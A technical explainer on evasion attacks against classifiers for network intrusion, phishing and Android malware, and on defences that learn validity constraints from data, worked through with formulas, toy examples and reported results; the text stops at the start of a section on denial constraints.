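# Enforcing data-derived validity constraints against evasion attacks on classifiers

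## Evasion attacks and what makes an input valid

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, puts it in the wrong one. For example, spammers add innocent words to a message until the filter lets it through, and malware authors pad an app with harmless code until a scanner passes it. Many of the altered inputs that researchers generate could not exist in practice, because they combine properties that never occur together in genuine network traffic, web pages or apps. Defenders can learn from past data which properties occur together in genuine inputs, and reject or correct inputs that don't match.

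### Classifiers, feature vectors and attacks

During training, an algorithm adjusts a classifier's parameters (its internal numbers) on labeled examples to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers. During deployment, the model labels new inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places evasion attacks in the deployment stage. The attacker modifies inputs, not the model, to create adversarial examples, which resemble the originals but receive a different label.

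Most classifiers cannot take an app or a network connection directly. They work on a feature vector, a list of numbers in which each position, or feature, describes one property of the object. In the intrusion detectors described in *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026), one module groups packets into flows (a flow is the traffic of one communication), and a second calculates statistics for each flow, such as the average gap between packets. A neural network then labels the resulting vector malicious or benign. Android malware detectors more often record whether particular items are present in an app. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) explains that an extractor lists the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and similar items as strings of text. The detector keeps a fixed vocabulary of such strings, often 10,000, and writes a 1 for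 each string that occurs in the app and a 0 for each that does not.

Evasion attacks predate deep learning. More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could beat word-based filters by adding "good words" typical of legitimate email. Liang and colleagues later used the same idea against the phishing-page classifier then running in the Chrome browser. Attackers in the field can use cruder methods. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

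Researchers, by contrast, mostly do optimise, and their standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker needs access to the model's internals. From these the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for every feature whether raising or lowering it would make the model more wrong. PGD then moves all the features a small step in the harmful direction, and if the total change now exceeds a preset limit, the perturbation budget, it pulls the input back inside. It repeats this many times:

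$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label, *θ* the parameters, *L* the loss, *α* the step size and *S* the set of changes the budget allows. Π pulls the result back into the budget. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than this one. Evaluators now also use AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) reports that AutoAttack has exposed inflated claims of robustness across the literature.

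The formula does not constrain how features relate to one another. The budget limits how far the input moves, but PGD can otherwise combine feature values in any way that raises the loss.

### Why pictures tolerate this and network flows do not

For images, that freedom rarely produces an invalid input. A pixel's brightness is a number from 0 to 255, and an attacker can change one pixel without changing its neighbours. If every change is small, the result is still an image and nearly always shows the same thing.

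Changing a single feature can make a network flow invalid, whatever the size of the change. TCP and UDP are two protocols for carrying data across the internet. TCP uses flags, control bits that open, acknowledge and close a connection, and UDP has none. A vector that describes a UDP flow with TCP flags set therefore describes nothing that a network could carry. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) uses this as its basic example. In the paper's experiments on intrusion and phishing data, up to 82% of the adversarial examples that PGD produced broke some relationship that the genuine data obeyed.

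A validity constraint, which many papers call a domain constraint, is a relationship among features that genuine inputs obey. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on tabular data (data in rows and columns, which covers most feature vectors outside images, sound and text) and sorts the constraints they respected. Thirty-eight studies kept each feature within its permitted type and range, so that an age stays a whole number between 0 and 120. Thirty-three barred changes to features that an attacker cannot alter, such as a date of birth. Only 28 respected dependencies between features, such as total debt being the sum of mortgage debt and credit card debt. Dependencies are the hardest constraints to write down, but a defender gains most from enforcing them, because checking each feature's range separately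 would not catch a UDP flow with TCP flags.

Of the 19 studies in the review that enforced dependencies explicitly, 14 took the constraints from experts, who wrote rules from their knowledge of the field, and five extracted them from data by methods such as linear regression and the mining of logical rules. An expert's rule about TCP flags follows from the protocol's specification, so a genuine flow should break it only through a recording error. But experts are slow and overlook things, particularly in data with many layers of derived features. Learning constraints from data avoids that labour and finds patterns that are not in any specification. Sheatsley and colleagues found that their method had learned a pattern in failed TCP connections that occurred almost exclusively in probe attacks, in which an intruder tests which services a network offers. That pattern describes the traffic in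 one dataset, and future traffic may not follow it. If a legitimate but rare combination is missing from the data, the learned rules may forbid it.

Besides being valid, an altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose. Malware must still steal or spy, and a phishing page must still look like the bank's. An attacker could slow a flood of traffic to the pace of ordinary browsing, and the resulting flow would be valid, but it would no longer overwhelm the server. Sheatsley and colleagues call these limits adversarial constraints. Where they could not replay an altered flow to see whether it still did damage, they required each feature to stay within the range observed for that type of attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, this kept the packet rate of a flooding attack above roughly 0.75. A defender has no reason to enforce adversarial constraints, since an attack that no longer works does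 not need to be blocked. They matter for measuring the threat, because an evaluation that ignores them will count harmless inputs as successful attacks.

### Feature space and problem space

Researchers call the set of possible feature vectors the feature space, and the set of real objects they describe (apps, flows, web pages) the problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) treats feature extraction as a function φ that maps an object *z* to its vector *x*. PGD produces an altered vector, but an attacker needs an altered object, and so has to find one that φ maps to that vector.

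For software, it is usually impossible to turn a modified feature vector back into a program. Feature extraction discards information, so many different apps share one vector. On the Android dataset that Herzog and colleagues used, a vocabulary of 10,000 strings retained a median of only 28% of an app's strings. Some vectors also correspond to no working app. The attacker also cannot propagate the gradient back through the feature extractor φ to find which line of code to edit, because extracting features from a program is not differentiable.

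The attacker is left to edit the object and compute the resulting feature vector, but an edit can add features the attacker did not intend. For example, adding a system call that benign apps often contain also requires valid parameters and the libraries the call depends on. These add further features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If *δ* is the change the attacker wanted and *η* the side effects, the new app has the vector *x* + *δ* + *η*. The attacker generally cannot compute *η* in advance, and it may help or spoil the evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a successful attack in feature space is necessary for one in problem space. It is sufficient only if the attacker can also turn every permitted change of features into a working object. This is roughly true of images, where the attacker can set each pixel freely.

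An altered feature vector is realisable if some working object could produce it. Careful authors now distinguish realisability from success against the model. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri and colleagues (2026) changed the features of network flows without regard to protocol rules, so they present the results as a vulnerability of the model and do not claim that an attacker could generate the traffic.

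An input can pass a validity check without being realisable. Constraints learned from feature vectors apply only to those vectors, and Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the features may not capture some requirements on real objects, such as a program being of ordinary size. Learned constraints can therefore catch some impossible inputs and miss others. They can also reject an unusual object that works.

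Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements that an attack on real objects should state and meet:

1. Available transformations: the attacker can actually make the change. Many Android attacks only add code, since removing it might break the malware.
2. Preserved semantics: the altered object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers check this with a set of tests.
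3. Plausibility: the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: the change survives routine cleaning before classification, such as the removal of program code that can never run.

Herzog and colleagues still used these four requirements in November 2026, but Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, accept the first two and argue that the last two should not be strict. They write that fooling an automatic detector and fooling a human analyst are separate goals, and that nobody has run studies with people to test whether the supposedly plausible apps look plausible. On preprocessing, they know of no machine-learning malware detector that carries out the cleaning steps in question, and finding dead code reliably is hard. That is a fair description of current detectors, but for a defender considering a validity check, the fourth requirement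 is the one to keep, because the check is itself a filter in front of the classifier that an attack must get through.

### Enforcing constraints and measuring the effect

The simplest way to use a constraint theory, the full set of constraints learned from a dataset, is to reject any input that violates one of them. A defender can instead project the input onto the constraints, changing it as little as possible until it satisfies them, and then classify the result. This differs from the projection in PGD, which enforces only the budget. Developers can also use constraints in adversarial training, where they train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They would choose examples that satisfy the constraints, so that the model trains on inputs it might receive. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a method by Simonetto and colleagues that adds new constraints by computing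 extra yes-or-no features from existing ones. Genuine inputs satisfy the added constraints automatically, while an attacker who does not know about them will probably violate them. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may satisfy the constraints and get past the check.

Three quantities describe what enforcement achieves. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs labeled correctly, robust accuracy is the share of inputs labeled correctly under attack, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine inputs that the constraints reject. If a classifier correctly labels 950 of 1,000 genuine test inputs, its clean accuracy is 95%. If an attacker then alters all 1,000 and the classifier labels 400 correctly, its robust accuracy is 40%. Suppose the defender adds a rejection step that stops 240 of the 600 adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier. If each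 of these rejections counts as a success, robust accuracy rises to 64%. The same step also rejects 20 of the 1,000 unaltered inputs, a false rejection rate of 2%. If the classifier had labeled 19 of those 20 correctly and each rejection counts as an error, clean accuracy falls to 93.1%.

Sheatsley and colleagues chose to count an adversarial example as correctly classified if it still violates the constraints after attempted repair, and their reported accuracy gain of up to 34% reflects that choice. They also found that constraints learned from training data rejected 1.7% of unaltered test inputs in the intrusion data and 0.45% in the phishing data. These rates are small, but on a network that carries a million genuine flows a day, a 1.7% rate would mean wrongly rejecting 17,000 of them.

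Robust accuracy means little unless the attack and its budget are reported with it. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network that labelled 85.7% of unaltered phishing data correctly. Averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, its accuracy was 72.5% under PGD and 61.0% under a simpler attack that takes one large step. PGD should be the stronger attack, but their default setting of ten steps of 0.01 each can move a feature by at most 0.1, so at the larger budgets PGD left most of the allowed change unused. Testing with only this version of PGD would have made the classifier look considerably more robust than it was.

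## Learning constraints as logical rules

Sheatsley and colleagues learned their constraints with a procedure that takes six lines of pseudocode. It lists every rule that could hold among the features, then deletes each rule that any genuine input in the data violates. The remaining rules form the constraint theory.

### Listing the rules and deleting the broken ones

Each rule is a clause, a set of conditions joined by "or". An input satisfies a clause if it meets at least one condition, and it satisfies the theory only if it satisfies every clause. Clauses can express if-then rules, because "if the flow is UDP, it has no TCP flags" is equivalent to "the flow is not UDP, or it has no TCP flags". A theory written this way is in conjunctive normal form (CNF).

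With two yes-or-no features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, there are four candidate clauses (∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not"):

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \qquad (x_1 \lor \neg x_2) \qquad (\neg x_1 \lor x_2) \qquad (\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$$

Each of the four possible inputs breaks exactly one of these clauses, so the full list rejects every input. Suppose the data contain one input in which both features are false and one in which both are true. The first breaks *x*₁ ∨ *x*₂ and the second breaks ¬*x*₁ ∨ ¬*x*₂, so the algorithm deletes both clauses. The remaining two, *x*₁ ∨ ¬*x*₂ and ¬*x*₁ ∨ *x*₂, are both true only when *x*₁ and *x*₂ have the same value, which is the pattern in the data.

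This method learns constraints from valid inputs alone, whereas some others also need invalid ones. It begins by forbidding everything, and each valid input can only lift prohibitions, so an invalid example could at most confirm a prohibition already in force. This is a practical advantage because standard datasets contain no invalid inputs. A network monitor, for example, records only flows that occurred. Sheatsley and colleagues' intrusion data contain four kinds of attack alongside ordinary traffic, and the malicious flows count as valid because a network carried them. The theory therefore only separates possible inputs from impossible ones, and the classifier must determine which are harmful.

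The algorithm comes from Leslie Valiant. *Learning Constraints from Examples* (De Raedt, Passerini and Teso, 2018) describes it as generate-and-test and points out that it assumes data without noise. One corrupted record permanently deletes every clause it breaks. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on tabular classifiers, makes this one of its main objections to the method, because a single malformed sample can remove a rule that holds for 99% of samples or more. An attacker who could slip a few strange flows into the training data could exploit the same weakness.

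### Categories and ranges

Most features have more than two possible values. For a feature with several categories, Sheatsley and colleagues let each part of a clause list a set of values, and an input satisfies that part if its value is in the set. The set must contain at least one value but not all of them, because every input would then satisfy the clause.

Their example has two features. Let *x*₁ be the protocol, with 0 for TCP and 1 for UDP. Let *x*₂ be the service that uses it, with A for SSH (remote login), B for DNS (which looks up internet addresses) and C for NTP (which sets clocks). There are two permitted sets for the protocol, {0} and {1}, and six for the service, so the algorithm starts with 12 candidate clauses. Four observations reduce them to two:

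| Observation | Meaning | Clauses deleted | Clauses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, A) | SSH over TCP | 3 | 9 |
| (0, B) | DNS over TCP | 2 | 7 |
| (1, B) | DNS over UDP | 3 | 4 |
| (1, C) | NTP over UDP | 2 | 2 |

For instance, SSH over TCP breaks every clause that demands UDP or a service from a set without A. There are three such sets: {B}, {C} and {B, C}. The final theory is

$$(\text{protocol} = \text{TCP} \;\lor\; \text{service} \in \{\text{DNS}, \text{NTP}\}) \;\land\; (\text{protocol} = \text{UDP} \;\lor\; \text{service} \in \{\text{SSH}, \text{DNS}\})$$

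where ∧ means "and". In other words, a flow that isn't TCP must carry DNS or NTP, and a flow that isn't UDP must carry SSH or DNS. The input (0, C), NTP over TCP, is not UDP and carries neither SSH nor DNS, so the theory rejects it. It also rejects (1, A), SSH over UDP, which is not TCP and carries neither DNS nor NTP. Nobody told the algorithm that these two combinations are invalid. It kept the prohibitions because no observation contradicted them.

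A continuous feature such as a packet rate can take a different value in almost every flow, so the algorithm cannot list all its values. Sheatsley and colleagues first divided each continuous feature into ranges with OPTICS (Ordering Points to Identify the Clustering Structure), a clustering algorithm that groups nearby values. The rule learner then treats each range as a category. They chose OPTICS over simpler methods because it finds the number of groups itself, and setting that number in advance would assume knowledge of the constraints before learning them.

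Clusters make sense for features whose values bunch together. Internet packets, for example, tend to be either small or large. If the largest small packet is well below the smallest large one, no genuine packet falls in the gap between them, and a theory built on ranges can exclude that gap.

Cutting values into ranges also loses information, because the learner cannot detect any dependency inside a range. For example, a web address cannot contain more digits than characters. Suppose one range covers addresses of 40 to 80 characters and another covers counts of 30 to 60 digits. A genuine address with 70 characters and 35 digits falls into this pair of ranges, so the theory must accept the pair, and it then accepts an impossible address with 45 characters and 55 digits. Attackers prefer small changes, which are the most likely to stay within a range. Ben-Tov and colleagues got better results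 from k-means, a common clustering algorithm in which the user sets the number of groups, than from OPTICS. They used four ranges per continuous feature on two datasets and six on a third.

### How many values a clause may list

The method's main setting is *k*, the largest number of values that each part of a clause may list. The protocol example needs *k* = 2 because both surviving clauses list two services. At *k* = 1, every candidate clause pairs one protocol with one service. The four observations delete all six candidates, so the theory accepts everything.

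Sheatsley and colleagues use a 16-point grid to show the effect of *k*. One feature takes the values A to D and the other 1 to 4. The observations in the data are (A, 4), (B, 4), (C, 4) and (D, 1). For each point not in the data, the table shows the smallest *k* at which the learned theory rejects it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1 | observed |
| **B** | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1 | observed |
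| **C** | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1 | observed |
| **D** | observed | *k* = 2 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |

At *k* = 1 there are 16 candidate clauses, each with one letter and one number. Only "D or 4" survives. It accepts all of row D and column 4. These seven points are the four observations and three that never occurred.

At *k* = 2, the theory can include a clause such as "A or B, or else 1 or 4". All four observations satisfy it, but (D, 2) and (D, 3) do not. The theory now accepts five points, of which only (D, 4) is not in the data.

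At *k* = 3, each part of a clause lists all the values but one, so each clause rejects exactly one point of the grid. For example, "A, B or C, or else 1, 2 or 3" rejects only (D, 4). Each observation removes the one clause that rejects it, and the 12 remaining clauses reject the 12 other points. The theory has memorised the data, so it would reject any new input, even a genuine one.

Sheatsley and colleagues prove that any input a theory rejects at one value of *k* is also rejected at every higher value, up to the point of memorisation. In their experiments they used *k* = 1, the most permissive setting, to measure how much constraints protect against what they call the worst-case adversary, the one the constraints restrict least.

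### Soundness and completeness

A theory is sound if every input it accepts is valid under the true constraints, and complete if it accepts every valid input. Soundness prevents an attacker from getting an invalid input past the check, and completeness keeps the false rejection rate at zero. Either property is easy to achieve alone. An empty theory is complete because it accepts everything, and the full list of candidate clauses is sound because it rejects everything.

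Sheatsley and colleagues state that their approach learns a sound theory, which could be mistaken for a description of the theory in their experiments. The guarantee holds when the algorithm starts from the full list of candidates, including those that list all values but one. The resulting theory is at the memorising end of the scale. It accepts only inputs that match an observation on every feature, so if the observations are valid, everything it accepts is valid. At *k* = 1 the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the true constraint on the grid is that D goes with 1 and every other letter goes with 4, the *k* = 1 theory accepts (D, 2), (D, 3) and (D, 4), which are all invalid.

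A weaker guarantee still holds if clauses with the chosen *k* can express the true constraints. Every true clause is then on the starting list, and none is deleted because no genuine input breaks one, so the finished theory is sound. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) proves its result under a similar condition, that the rule to be learned belongs to the class of formulas the algorithm searches. A defender cannot know whether the constraints on protocols or phishing pages fit the format with *k* = 1, and the constraint in the protocol and service example does not.

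Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a *k* = 1 theory of about 51,000 clauses, learned from a bank's marketing records. To measure completeness, they ran it on 1,500 fresh records, and it accepted 99.1% of them. To measure soundness, they took four rules known to hold in this data. For example, a client whom the bank has never contacted before must have "unknown" as the outcome of the previous campaign. They altered records that the theory had accepted so that each broke one of the rules, and the theory rejected only 7.9% of the altered records. Four rules on one dataset are a small test, but other rules would have to give a much higher rate for the theory to look strict.

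The form of the clauses explains much of this. A *k* = 1 clause lists one value for every feature, and an input satisfies it by matching the list in any position. With 11 features, the clause rejects only inputs that differ from the list in all 11 positions. If a genuine record matches the list in three positions, an attacker can change two of those features in any way and the record will still satisfy the clause. A theory made of these clauses is better at catching attacks like PGD, which change every feature at once, than attacks that make a record contradictory by changing one or two features.

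The same team also tried denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of comparisons between two records. Their mining method tolerates a small share of violations, so it doesn't discard a good rule because of one bad record. A set of 5,000 denial constraints caught 75.1% of the altered records but accepted only 88.3% of the genuine ones. A defender who rejects every record that fails the check would therefore reject nearly 12% of genuine records, compared with 0.9% under the *k* = 1 theory.

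Completeness depends on how much data the learner has seen, because a false clause stays in the theory until a genuine input breaks it. Valiant's proof limits the damage. As long as the current theory still rejects at least a fraction 1/*h* of genuine inputs, each new observation has at least that chance of deleting a clause, and there are only so many clauses to delete. With *S* candidates, it is enough to draw

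$$L = 2h\,(S + \ln h)$$

genuine inputs at random. The probability is then at least 1 − 1/*h* that the learned theory wrongly rejects less than 1/*h* of genuine inputs from the same source. Sheatsley and colleagues' intrusion data give about 10,000 candidates at *k* = 1 and 125,973 training samples, which corresponds to *h* ≈ 6.3. The theorem therefore promises a false rejection rate below 16%, with a probability of 84%. The measured rate of 1.7% was far better than this worst-case promise. The proof covers any source of data, however awkward. Theorists have since sharpened it for special cases: *Learning CNF formulas from uniform random solutions in the local lemma regime* (2025) shows that Valiant's algorithm can recover certain classes of formula exactly, but from solutions drawn uniformly at random, which real traffic is not.

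The theory behind that 1.7%, learned from training data alone, had 5,874 clauses, and its counterpart for the phishing data had 2,143. The main experiments used theories learned from the full datasets, including test inputs, which had 5,330 and 1,995 clauses. Genuine test inputs evidently violated several hundred rules that held throughout the training data. The theories in the main experiments accepted every unaltered test input by construction, so those experiments could not reveal any false rejections.

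A *k* = 1 theory gives attackers more room than any other theory this method can learn from the same data. But it may not represent a true worst-case adversary, because it may forbid valid inputs that are missing from the data, and a real attacker could use them.

### The cost of listing everything

At *k* = 1 the number of candidate clauses is the number of values of the first feature, times the number of values of the second, and so on through all the features. The algorithm checks each candidate against each sample, so its running time is proportional to

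$$|E| \cdot \prod_i |X_i|$$

where |*E*| is the number of samples and |*X*ᵢ| is the number of values or ranges of feature *i*. Twice as many samples take twice as long. One additional yes-or-no feature also doubles the time, and ten of them multiply it by about a thousand. Sheatsley and colleagues timed the algorithm on three datasets and estimated the time for two more, all after reducing the number of features:

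| Dataset | Samples | Candidate clauses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD (network intrusion) | 150,000 | 10,000 | 180 seconds |
| Phishing (web pages) | 10,000 | 8,400 | 7 seconds |
| CICDDoS2019 (flooding attacks) | 2.5 million | 13,000 | 76 minutes |
| DREBIN (Android apps) | 120,000 | 560,000 | 2.2 hours (estimate) |
| a9a (personal incomes) | 46,000 | 7.6 million | 11 hours (estimate) |

For NSL-KDD and Phishing, the two datasets in the main experiments, the whole process took just over three days and about one day respectively. OPTICS used nearly all of that time, and clause learning took very little. The team had configured OPTICS to compare every value with every other, so its running time grew with the square of the number of samples. In supplementary tests, they ran OPTICS on random samples of 1% of the NSL-KDD training data, and it consistently found 16 of the 18 clusters it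 had identified across the features. A defender who can tolerate slightly different ranges could therefore avoid most of the delay by sampling.

The growth with the number of features is harder to avoid. NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a dataset from a 1999 competition, has 41 features. Even if each took only two values, there would be about 2.2 trillion candidate clauses, and the algorithm would need more than a thousand years at the measured speed. Sheatsley and colleagues kept 11 of these features. On Phishing, a dataset of 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones, they kept 10 of 48.

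The reduction did not lower accuracy on Phishing, where earlier work had shown that those ten features were enough for the best accuracy, above 94%. On NSL-KDD, clean accuracy fell from 77% to 70%. Sheatsley and colleagues call this a minor impact, but it raises errors from 23 to 30 per hundred inputs. A defender who shrinks the classifier's input to make the constraints learnable accepts this loss on all traffic, whether or not anyone attacks, and must weigh it against whatever accuracy the constraints restore under attack. In principle the classifier could keep all 41 features while the constraints cover only 11, but an attacker could then alter the other 30 without breaking any rule.

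This approach is even less feasible for Android detectors. The 560,000 candidates in the DREBIN estimate correspond to about 19 yes-or-no features, but the detectors that Herzog and colleagues describe often use 10,000.

Raising *k* makes the list even longer. Ten features with four values each give about one million candidates with one value per part, and about 60 million with two. Ben-Tov and colleagues consider any *k* above 1 intractable in practice, so defenders can rarely get a stricter theory from this method. Computing time therefore forces the choice of *k* = 1, which also serves the aim of studying a worst case.

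Valiant's original algorithm does not grow this fast, because its *k* limits the number of conditions in a clause. With *k* = 2, a clause mentions at most two features. In Sheatsley and colleagues' version, every clause mentions every feature, and *k* limits the values listed for each. With 41 yes-or-no features, there are only 3,362 clauses of one or two conditions, compared with 2.2 trillion that mention all 41. Short clauses cannot express a rule that ties three or more features together, but they can express many of the rules that people cite as examples, such as the ban on TCP flags in UDP flows. If each category is recoded as a separate yes-or-no feature, they can also express the protocol and service rules. For a dataset with many features, Valiant's restriction looks like the more practical starting point.

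A learned theory is easy to update when the network changes and new kinds of flow appear. The algorithm checks the new observations against the existing clauses and deletes any that they break, without starting again. Restoring a clause is harder. If a service drops its support for a protocol, a combination that used to be genuine may no longer be, but the algorithm has already deleted the clause that would forbid it because older observations broke that clause. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest recording which clauses each observation causes the algorithm to delete, so that a defender who retires an outdated observation can restore the clauses that no other observation breaks.

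### The rules in the learned theory

A person cannot read through and understand a theory of 5,330 clauses that each mention 11 features. To find out what their theory contained, Sheatsley and colleagues wrote inputs that broke a rule they expected it to have learned, and checked whether it rejected them.

The algorithm learned that a TCP connection rejected by the other side has zero bytes sent, because the dataset counts bytes only after the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection. It also learned that a "land" packet, an opening packet whose source address and port are the same as its destination, gets no reply. Experts on intrusion detection had written constraints of this kind by hand, and the algorithm found them without help. Other rules in the learned theory describe patterns in particular attacks rather than limits of the network.

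The rule about rejected connections shows that learned constraints depend closely on the measuring equipment. A monitor that counts bytes from the first packet could record a nonzero count for the same connection, which the theory would rule out as impossible. A defender has to learn the constraints from features computed the same way as those the deployed classifier will receive.

The queries show that the theory rejects certain invalid inputs, but they give limited evidence about the theory as a whole. An input written to test one rule may fail because of an unrelated clause, and the queries don't measure what share of the clauses reflects real limits. Sheatsley and colleagues were still working on a systematic comparison with internet protocol specifications when they published.

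Reducing the features also removed some of the best-known rules. The 11 features kept in NSL-KDD include the bytes sent in each direction, the final status of the connection and several error rates, but not the protocol or the service. The theory in the experiments therefore could not contain the two rules that Sheatsley and colleagues use to explain constraints: SSH runs only over TCP, and UDP flows have no TCP flags.

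## Learning dependencies among many features

Sheatsley and colleagues' clause learner cannot handle an Android detector with 10,000 yes-or-no features. If clauses are limited to two conditions, a computer can check all of the about 200 million candidates, but most Android features are so rare that some possible pairs may never appear in the data. If two unrelated features each occur in one app in a thousand, there is an 89% chance that they never occur together in a dataset of 122,000 apps. The learner would then keep a clause forbidding the combination, although nothing prevents a developer from using both.

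In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) instead measured how strongly each pair of features is associated. Bostani's dissertation, *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (2025), reprints the final version as a chapter. The training data contained about 122,000 apps, some 11,000 of them malware, and the main experiments used the 10,000 features that best separated malware from benign apps.

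### Perfect and relatively strong dependencies

The measure for yes-or-no features is the phi coefficient, a form of correlation:

$$\varphi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{a\,(N-a)\,b\,(N-b)}}$$

Here *n*₁₁ is the number of apps with both features, *n*₀₀ the number with neither, and *n*₁₀ and *n*₀₁ the numbers with only one of them. *N* is the total number of apps, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of apps with each feature. If two features occur in exactly the same apps, φ is 1. If they are unrelated, φ is close to 0. It is also close to 0 for two rare features that never occur together, so they produce no rule.

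Bostani derives two types of constraint from these correlations. A perfect dependency is a pair of features with φ = 1. The two features presumably serve the same function, and an app that has only one of them may not work. Relatively strong dependencies are looser. The method sorts all features into groups, and each feature in an app should come with at least one other member of its group, because a permission that no code uses looks odd to an analyst and a cleaning tool can delete it.

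The groups come from an optimum-path forest, an algorithm that divides a graph into trees:

1. Make every feature a node, and connect every pair of nodes with an edge whose weight is their correlation.
2. From each set of features with correlations above 0.9, pick one feature at random as a prototype, the root of a tree.
3. Score every path from a prototype to another feature by its weakest link, the lowest correlation along the path.
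4. Assign each feature to the prototype that offers the highest-scoring path.

In symbols, with *P* as the set of prototypes and π as a path, the score of a feature *f* is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(f) = \max_{p \in P}\ \max_{\pi:\,p \to f}\ \min_{(u,v) \in \pi} \varphi(u,v)$$

The name "cost" comes from versions of the algorithm in which edges measure distance. Here a high value is good.

### A five-feature example

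This example uses 20 invented apps and five features. The first two features are the SEND_SMS permission and a call to SmsManager, the Android programming interface that sends text messages. The next two are the camera permission and a call that opens the camera. The fifth is the permission to record audio, which both video and messaging apps could use.

| Number of apps | SMS permission | SMS call | Camera permission | Camera call | Audio permission |
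|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | | | yes |
| 3 | | | yes | yes | |
| 1 | | | yes | | |
| 1 | yes | yes | | | |
| 7 | | | | | |

The SMS permission and the SMS call occur in the same five apps, so φ = 1 and they form a perfect dependency. Nine apps have both camera features, ten have neither, and one has only the permission. This gives

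$$\varphi = \frac{9 \cdot 10 - 1 \cdot 0}{\sqrt{10 \cdot 10 \cdot 9 \cdot 11}} \approx 0.905$$

Both pairs exceed 0.9, so each supplies a prototype. Say the random choice falls on the SMS call and the camera permission.

The audio permission now joins the camera tree, because the choice between the two trees depends on the weakest link in each path. The audio permission has a correlation of 0.49 with the camera call, which is linked to the camera permission at 0.905. The weakest link on this path is therefore 0.49, which is higher than the audio permission's correlation of 0.47 with the SMS call. A comparison of direct correlations alone would have favoured the SMS tree, since the audio permission's direct correlation with the camera permission is 0.41.

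The two SMS features must therefore appear together, and each of the remaining three must appear with at least one other feature from the camera group. Three of the 20 genuine apps break these constraints. Two have the audio permission and no camera feature, and one has the camera permission alone. The clause learner accepts every input it was trained on, but this method may not. Bostani does not expect genuine apps to satisfy every learned constraint, and the detector built on these constraints uses the share of an app's features that comply.

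The perfect dependency in the example is also stricter than Android's rule. Sending a message requires the permission, but an app may request the permission and never use it, and real data would include such apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps request the permission, and 60 of those 100 contain the call while no other apps do, φ is only 0.76, even though "the call requires the permission" has no exceptions. Correlation treats both directions alike, so it understates one-way rules. A two-condition clause would express this rule exactly.

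Scoring a path by its weakest link also has a drawback, because it ignores the path's length. A chain of ten features, each correlated at 0.5 with the next, can put the first and last in the same group even if the correlation between them is near zero. An attacker could then add one of them and use the other as its required companion.

### Evidence for the forest, and features that are not yes-or-no

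Bostani compared the forest with a simpler method that links each feature to its *N* most correlated features. For each method, Bostani generated adversarial examples under its constraints, retrained a linear malware detector on them, and measured the detector's accuracy on malware altered by a realistic attack.

| Source of the dependencies | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Optimum-path forest | 82.9% |
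| 20 most correlated features | 45.7% |
| 40 most correlated features | 64.6% |
| 60 most correlated features | 65.2% |
| 80 most correlated features | 69.4% |
| 100 most correlated features | 57.1% |
| 20 to 100 least correlated features | 11.6% to 24.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 96.6% and 96.8% throughout. The least correlated features gave poor results, which shows that correlation is informative. The forest beat the best simple setting by 13.5 percentage points. However, the attack prepared its examples against the original detector and did not adapt them to the retrained ones. The test also measures how useful the groups are for training, and groups could be useful without describing what an Android app can and cannot be. With the forest, the defender does not have to choose *N*, but someone still has to choose the limit for prototypes, set here at 0.9.

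The method runs in a manageable amount of time. Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs, and Bostani reports that computing correlations for a very large feature set can take over ten hours on one workstation. For a detector with 337 features, it took a few seconds.

Some detectors count how often an app uses each part of the Android system, rather than just recording whether it does. To constrain these counts, a defender needs to know which values fit together as well as which features do. Bostani fits a regression model on the training apps to predict one feature's value from another's. If an altered app makes 12 calls to one component, the model estimates how many calls a genuine app would make to a related component. Fitting one model to 120,000 samples took about 0.03 seconds. The model predicts a single typical value, without indicating how far a genuine app may depart from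 it. It also uses only one other feature, so its prediction will be poor where a value depends on several.

### Denial constraints

The denial constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested come from database engineers, who want to find the rules that a table obeys so that they can spot faulty entries. Each constraint lists comparisons that must never all hold at once for any two rows:

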